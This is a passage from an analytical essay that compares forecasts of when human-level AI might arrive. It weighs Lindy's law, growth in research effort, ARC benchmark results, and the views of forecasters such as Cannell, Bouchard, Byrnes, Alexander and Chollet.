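A more serious problem is that the law estimates when some advance of a given size will arrive, but that advance might not supply the missing ability. If only half of such advances would supply it, the 25% chance within three years falls to roughly one in eight.

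Growing research effort could shorten the wait. Alexander accepts that the easiest discoveries may be gone, but thinks the growing number of researchers, and eventually AI researchers, will more than make up for it. He calls Lindy's law "a useful upper bound". Suppose that effort doubles every three years and that we measure a paradigm's age in effort instead of time. The nine years since 2017 then contain as much work as 3.8 years at today's rate. The 25% point comes after another third of that work, which would take about thirteen months if effort kept growing at the same rate. The median wait falls from nine years to 2.7.

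That calculation assumes the extra researchers are looking for a new paradigm, but most of them are improving the present one. Alexander himself says that the leading companies won't risk pursuing alternatives while scaling still works. When it stops working, he expects a few months of confusion as they turn to existing proposals. This seems optimistic, since nobody knows whether any of those proposals would work. But the participant whose expectations swing between years and decades gives it some support, seeing OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, as evidence that companies can change methods when the old ones bring diminishing returns.

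How much AI itself will help find the next paradigm is also disputed. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects language models to help only in the way that Google and programming libraries do. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that a million-dollar prize had failed to solve, but a proof made with AI followed in November 2026. Inventing a learning algorithm has a less exact goal than proving a theorem. However, researchers can test a proposed algorithm by training a small system with it, so AI could plausibly do much of this search too.

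Finally, the method will take time to develop after it is discovered. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander says most of that time went into building up computing power that companies now have. If he is wrong and development again takes five years, human-level AI within ten years requires a discovery within five. For an advance as big as the transformer, that lowers the chance of a discovery in time from 53% to 36%.

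### What different forecasters expect

Jacob Cannell, who holds that the brain runs one general learning algorithm, made the most explicit forecast from scaling. His 2022 model says that the abilities of a well-designed network, biological or artificial, are roughly proportional to the total computation it has used in learning:

P = C × T

Here C is operations per training cycle and T is the number of cycles. Cannell estimated 2 × 10²² operations for a raven's brain, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 10²⁵ for a human brain. By extending the trend in computing, he predicted AI as capable as people between 2026 and 2032, with about a 75% chance of AGI by 2032. He expected that enlarging existing models would not be enough without new algorithms, but he thought that ideas were easy to come up with and that researchers mostly lacked the hardware to test them. In terms of the probability tree, he could accept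 that scaling alone fails and still expect little delay.

Yarrow Bouchard, who wrote the 2025 forum posts on scaling and on unsolved research problems, expects breakthroughs to take much longer. In April 2025, Bouchard's *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* predicted that AGI would not even be imminent by that date. Bouchard's reasons included low scores on the ARC puzzles, slow progress in robotics, little visible effect on productivity, and surveys in which most experts put AGI many decades away.

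| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cannell | 2022 | About 75% chance of AGI by 2032 |
| Bouchard | April 2025 | No AGI on 1 January 2030, and none imminent |
| Bouchard | October 2025 | Well under 0.1% chance of AGI before the end of 2032 |
| Byrnes | 2025, repeated in 2026 | A new paradigm leads to AGI in probably 5 to 25 years, possibly sooner or later |
| Alexander | May 2026 | If a new paradigm is needed, 25% chance of finding it within 3 to 5 years |
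| Chollet | September 2026 | AGI sooner than he had expected |

Byrnes and Bouchard both reject scaling as a route to human-level AI, but Byrnes's range for its arrival begins around 2030, while Bouchard gives it almost no chance of arriving before 2033. Bouchard treats the lack of a known solution as a strong reason to expect a long delay. Byrnes thinks it mostly makes the date uncertain, which seems more reasonable because unsolved problems have no standard waiting time. To justify a probability below one in a thousand, Bouchard would need evidence that researchers couldn't find and develop a new method within seven years, and the failure of the current method doesn't show that.

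### How earlier predictions have done

Chollet's forecasts are the easiest to check because he made them about his own tests. In 2024 he doubted that scaling language models would solve his first set of puzzles and said that existing methods had reached a plateau, according to *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet podcast*, a forum post about his interview with Patel. Six months later, o3 scored 75.7% on the puzzles. Chollet called this surprising and wrote that everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2024). His prediction was right about pretraining alone but wrong about pretraining combined with reinforcement learning. In 2025 he repeated the claim about pretraining, writing in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

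Chollet said in advance that a rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores would change his mind. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in April 2026 that he would regard any such rise as real progress towards AGI. He had also predicted that leading models would master the test in about a year, or faster if companies targeted it. Astra did so in six months. In a Hacker News thread started by intenex, a reader quotes him as saying that progress had been "about 2x faster than I anticipated".

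Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), summarising a report by The Decoder, reports that Chollet brought his AGI forecast forward as a result, but gives no new date. How far it is reasonable to revise a forecast depends on the rest of the tree. With the invented numbers above, raising the chance that scaling supplies the ability from 50% to 70% raises the total only from 64% to 70%.

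Bouchard's forecast for 2030 is still unresolved, but models no longer get the low scores on the ARC puzzles that were one of its main supports. Bouchard had written in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* that solving these puzzles wouldn't make a system an AGI, though failing them showed that it wasn't one. This is a reasonable view of the test, but a forecaster who lowers the probability of AGI when models fail has to raise it when they pass. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance, thinks models have a 30% chance of passing a test, and would lower the forecast to 5% if they failed. A pass must then raise the forecast to about 22%, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average 10% (0.3 × 22% + 0.7 × 5% ≈ 10%).

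The period covered by Cannell's forecast has only just begun. Leading systems have used at least as much training computation as he estimated for a human brain, but they still scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, so computation alone evidently didn't determine how capable they were. Astra's success six months later makes his dates look more plausible, although the shortfall in ordinary office work counts against saying they have come true. Byrnes has made fewer predictions that can be checked yet. He admitted in early 2026 that language models' abilities would have surprised him if he had been forced to predict them.

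Forecasts of AGI are comparable only if the forecasters say what would count as AGI. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". TNW reports that Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, replied that the evidence was lacking. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition or a test. Byrnes does give an example of what he would expect AGI to do, which is to write a business plan, found a company and bring its revenue to $1 billion a year with no human help.

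### Whether progress could come suddenly

Most forecasts assume that a new method would start out weak and improve over several years, as language models did. Byrnes thinks a brain-like method could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with 0 to 30 more person-years of research, so thirty people might finish the work within a year. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, the same step takes millions of person-years.

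Byrnes starts from the cortex, which he describes as one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The same design, unchanged, let people invent farming, computers and rockets. Someone learning to operate an unfamiliar robot improves within hours, and nobody has to develop a new kind of brain for robotics. If a machine had an equally general algorithm, engineers wouldn't need to adapt it to each field either. He thinks most AI research now goes into that adaptation.

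He also expects the method to need very little hardware, perhaps a single gaming graphics card for a system that learns and thinks at human speed. Even if he is right, thirty years of experience at that speed would take thirty years on one card. Many companies could easily afford 360 cards, and spreading the learning over them could in principle reduce the time to a month. Experience that depends on real people or physical experiments would be much harder to speed up.

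The main objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable method, or at least a weaker version that made money and attracted competitors. Byrnes concedes that sudden leaps are rare in technologies with great profit potential, but cites exceptions such as wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably nuclear chain reactions. He also argues that the cortex shows that an important learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

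The cortex is good evidence that the algorithm exists, but not that the first working copy would be nearly complete. A version with one part missing might learn slowly, or learn only some things, and researchers could spend years finding out why. EMPA, for example, learned games about as efficiently as people did but didn't turn into a general learner. A central estimate of thirty person-years therefore seems much too confident, though it's plausible that progress would be faster than it was with language models, given how much hardware and expertise companies already have.

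Alexander and Byrnes agree that a new paradigm might come soon, but they disagree about whether present trends help forecast it. Alexander expects a new paradigm to pick up where language models stop and progress to continue at about the same rate, so he thinks extrapolating from current models is still the best way to forecast. If Byrnes is right, the decisive work could be in obscure papers about toy models, and language models' scores, whether rising or flat, would give almost no warning of the new paradigm.
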